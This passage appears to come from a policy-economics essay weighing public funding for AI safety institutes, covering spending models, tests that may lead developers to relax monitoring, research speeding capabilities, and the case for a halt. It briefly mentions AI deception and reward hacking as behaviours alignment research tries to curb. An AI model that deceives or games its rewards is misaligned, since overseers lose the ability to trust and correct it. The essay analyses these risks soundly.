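The baseline result also seems inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower each person's chance of dying from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million a life is worth only $33,000. This appears to be because the model compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the loss of one year's consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the best level of spending in the baseline falls to zero. But if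 the risk over the decade were 5% instead of 1%, the best level in the corrected model would still be about 8% of GDP. Jones's conclusion may be right, but only if the risk is higher or the research more effective than he assumes in his baseline.

His simpler argument does not have this problem. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or roughly 5% of income a year for two decades. If the spending removed the whole risk, people should pay up to that amount.

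The model is little help in setting a testing institute's budget. In the baseline, the first $100 million would lower the risk by about a millionth of a percentage point. The worked example above gives a reduction of 0.015 points, which assumes that money is more than 10,000 times as effective. Early spending may well achieve much more than later spending, but neither figure is based on measurement. At the high end, $310 billion would pay for more than 650,000 posts at the $472,000 that NIST has requested for each, and there are not that many qualified people.

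### When a passed test makes people careless

So far c and a have been zero or higher, but public testing could also increase the risk. A developer whose model passes an official test may release it sooner or watch it less closely. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability d, and close monitoring would stop a share m of the resulting disasters. Suppose also that a test catches a share s of dangerous models, and the developer holds back the ones it catches.

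risk with monitoring and no test = d(1 − m)

risk with a test and no monitoring = d(1 − s)

If the developer stops monitoring models that pass the test, the test reduces the risk only if s, the share of dangerous models it catches, is greater than m, the share of disasters that monitoring would stop. For example, if 10% of models are dangerous, monitoring would stop half of the disasters, and the test catches 40% of dangerous models, then the risk rises from 5% to 6%. If the developer keeps monitoring models that pass, the risk falls to 3%.

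The best reply is that an institute can refuse to award passes. AISI already describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which gives a developer little to advertise. Competition also pushes developers to release models quickly with or without a test, so many would have been released anyway. Both points suggest that careful reporting can keep the danger small, though it would not remove it, particularly for evaluations whose results may not carry over to real use.

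### Whether research speeds up AI or delays regulation

Safety research can also make dangerous systems arrive sooner. AISI's elicitation techniques, for instance, would help anyone who wanted a better hacking agent, and an alignment method that made agents more reliable would encourage companies to use them for more important work. If a discovery shortened the average wait for dangerous systems from 36 months to 33, a two-year project's chance of finishing in time would fall from 51% to 48%.

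Public institutes are too small to change the pace of the industry much by accident. AISI's annual budget is less than a ten-thousandth of the AI investment expected worldwide in 2026. A funder can reduce this risk further by keeping some methods private and choosing work with little commercial use. A major breakthrough in alignment could still change the industry's pace substantially, but it would probably also have a large safety benefit.

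Another worry is that a government can use its institute as an excuse not to pass laws. There is some evidence for this in Britain, where AISI has grown while Labour's promised rules have not appeared. But the United States spends far less on testing and has no comparable federal law either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Washington has not even acted on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. They blame weak government capacity, which would hold back both funding and rules.

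Regulation also depends on tests, because a regulator can hardly order a developer to reduce a risk that nobody can show exists. Research funding replaces regulation mainly when ministers treat the funding as a reason not to regulate.

### The case for a halt instead

The most fundamental objection, made by people who want to stop the development of more powerful AI, is that research cannot catch up. If they are right, the chance of finding a remedy in time is close to zero and grants for alignment achieve almost nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for a halt that covers every relevant company and government. Some economic modelling also supports stopping. In its baseline case, *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that society should develop transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%, which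 is less than the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022. That threshold is no more reliable than the estimates of extinction risk that people would compare with it.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, accepts that alignment may be impossible to solve within a few years, but still supports research. She argues that a government running its own advanced AI development should keep measuring how hard alignment is, for instance by checking whether methods that reduce deception and reward hacking still work on larger models. If they stop working, the government would have grounds to halt before a catastrophe. She also proposes research into how to verify that other countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. On this view, the research can be valuable even if it never produces a remedy, because f includes finding the problem.

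A halt could in turn make research more useful, because delaying dangerous systems by a few months improves a project's chance of being ready in time as much as finishing the project a few months sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor object that restrictions might delay those systems by only a few months, since the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up, but even that delay would help.

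Supporters of a halt can reply that governments will always ask for more evidence. They have some reason to think so, since the British prime minister responded to the AISI directors' letter by seeking an international agreement at a summit a year later. If the letter's warning was not enough to stop anything, better research will not be enough either unless governments decide beforehand which results would make them act.
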